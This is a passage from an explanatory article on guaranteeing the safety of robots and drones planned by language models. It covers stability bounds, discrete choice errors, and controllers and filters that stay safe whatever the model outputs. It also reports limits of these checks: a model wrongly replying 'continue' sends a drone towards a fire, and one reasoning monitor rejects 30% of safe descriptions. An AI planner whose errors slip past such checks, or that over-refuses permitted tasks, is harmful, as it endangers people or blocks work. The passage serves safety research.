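They then assume that the controller is Lipschitz continuous in its parameters. In plain words, a small change in the instruction can change the command only by a proportionate amount:

$$\lVert \Delta u \rVert \le L\, \lVert \delta \rVert .$$

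Suppose the ideal speed for carrying a cup is 0.30 m/s and the model outputs 0.33 m/s, so the error $\delta$ is 0.03 m/s. If the controller sets acceleration to twice the gap between the target speed and the actual speed, $L$ is 2 per second and the acceleration command is off by 0.06 m/s².

The last ingredient is input-to-state stability. A system has this property if the effect of its starting position fades and a limited disturbance can push it only a limited distance from where it should be. For the speed controller, the gap between the actual and the ideal speed satisfies

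$$|\text{gap}(t)| \le |\text{gap}(0)|\,e^{-2t} + 0.03 .$$

If the robot starts from rest, the first term starts at 0.30 m/s and falls to 0.04 m/s after one second. The second term never exceeds the model's error, so a 10% error in the instruction leads to a lasting 10% error in the speed.

Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem". Each system's designer still has to prove that the fast loop has the stability property and that the language model's errors are bounded. The survey names the missing stability proofs as the field's main theoretical gap. It also says that nobody can yet bound the error in general, partly because a model can be confident when it is wrong.

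### Errors with no natural size

The template works for the cup's speed because speeds lie on a scale. Choosing the metal bowl when the user meant the plastic one is an error with no natural size. If software numbers the objects, the size of the error depends on the numbering. The distance between the bowls doesn't measure the error either, because putting the wrong one in the microwave does the same damage whether they stand 10 cm or a metre apart.

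An engineer could count every wrong choice as an error of size 1. With a finite number of objects, the Lipschitz condition then holds, but $L$ must be at least as large as the largest difference between any two commands. The resulting bound may show that the arm stays within its workspace, but it can't show which bowl ends up in the microwave.

Switching between discrete choices can also cause trouble even when each choice is fine by itself. If the model alternates between two landing sites, the drone may fly back and forth and reach neither. Du and Chan note that researchers have hardly analysed stability under such switches.

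Probability offers a partial solution. The survey assumes only that large errors are rare, and suggests conformal prediction as the most direct way to establish this. For discrete choices, conformal prediction can limit how often the right option is missing from the model's set of options, without measuring the size of the mistake.

### Safety without trust in the planner

AESOP's theorem does not assume any limit on the language model's error. Whichever option the model selects, the controller satisfies the constraints on position, speed and commands. This guarantee would hold even if the model's replies were random, because the controller can safely carry out every option on the list.

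This protection does not extend to task completion. The random program might send the drone to the holding zone every time, and the parcel would never arrive. To guarantee delivery, an engineer would have to show that the model eventually gives the right instruction and that the robot can carry it out. Safety only requires that the controller can refuse every unsafe instruction. A filter built on a barrier function can likewise keep the robot safe without relying on the model to give the right instruction.

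This works only for dangers that the constraints describe. AESOP's theorem covers neither a burning landing site nor an anomaly that the detector misses. If the language model wrongly replies "continue", the drone resumes its approach and descends towards the fire while every condition in the theorem still holds. The recovery regions also rest on assumptions, such as the controller's model treating hovering in the holding zone as safe indefinitely. A real drone can hover only until its battery runs down.

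FORTRESS extends the constraints to dangers such as fire and people, which makes them depend on learned models again. On the construction site, its most accurate version missed 18% of the unsafe descriptions. One of the prompted reasoning models missed none, but it rejected 30% of the safe descriptions and would take a few seconds to respond during an emergency.
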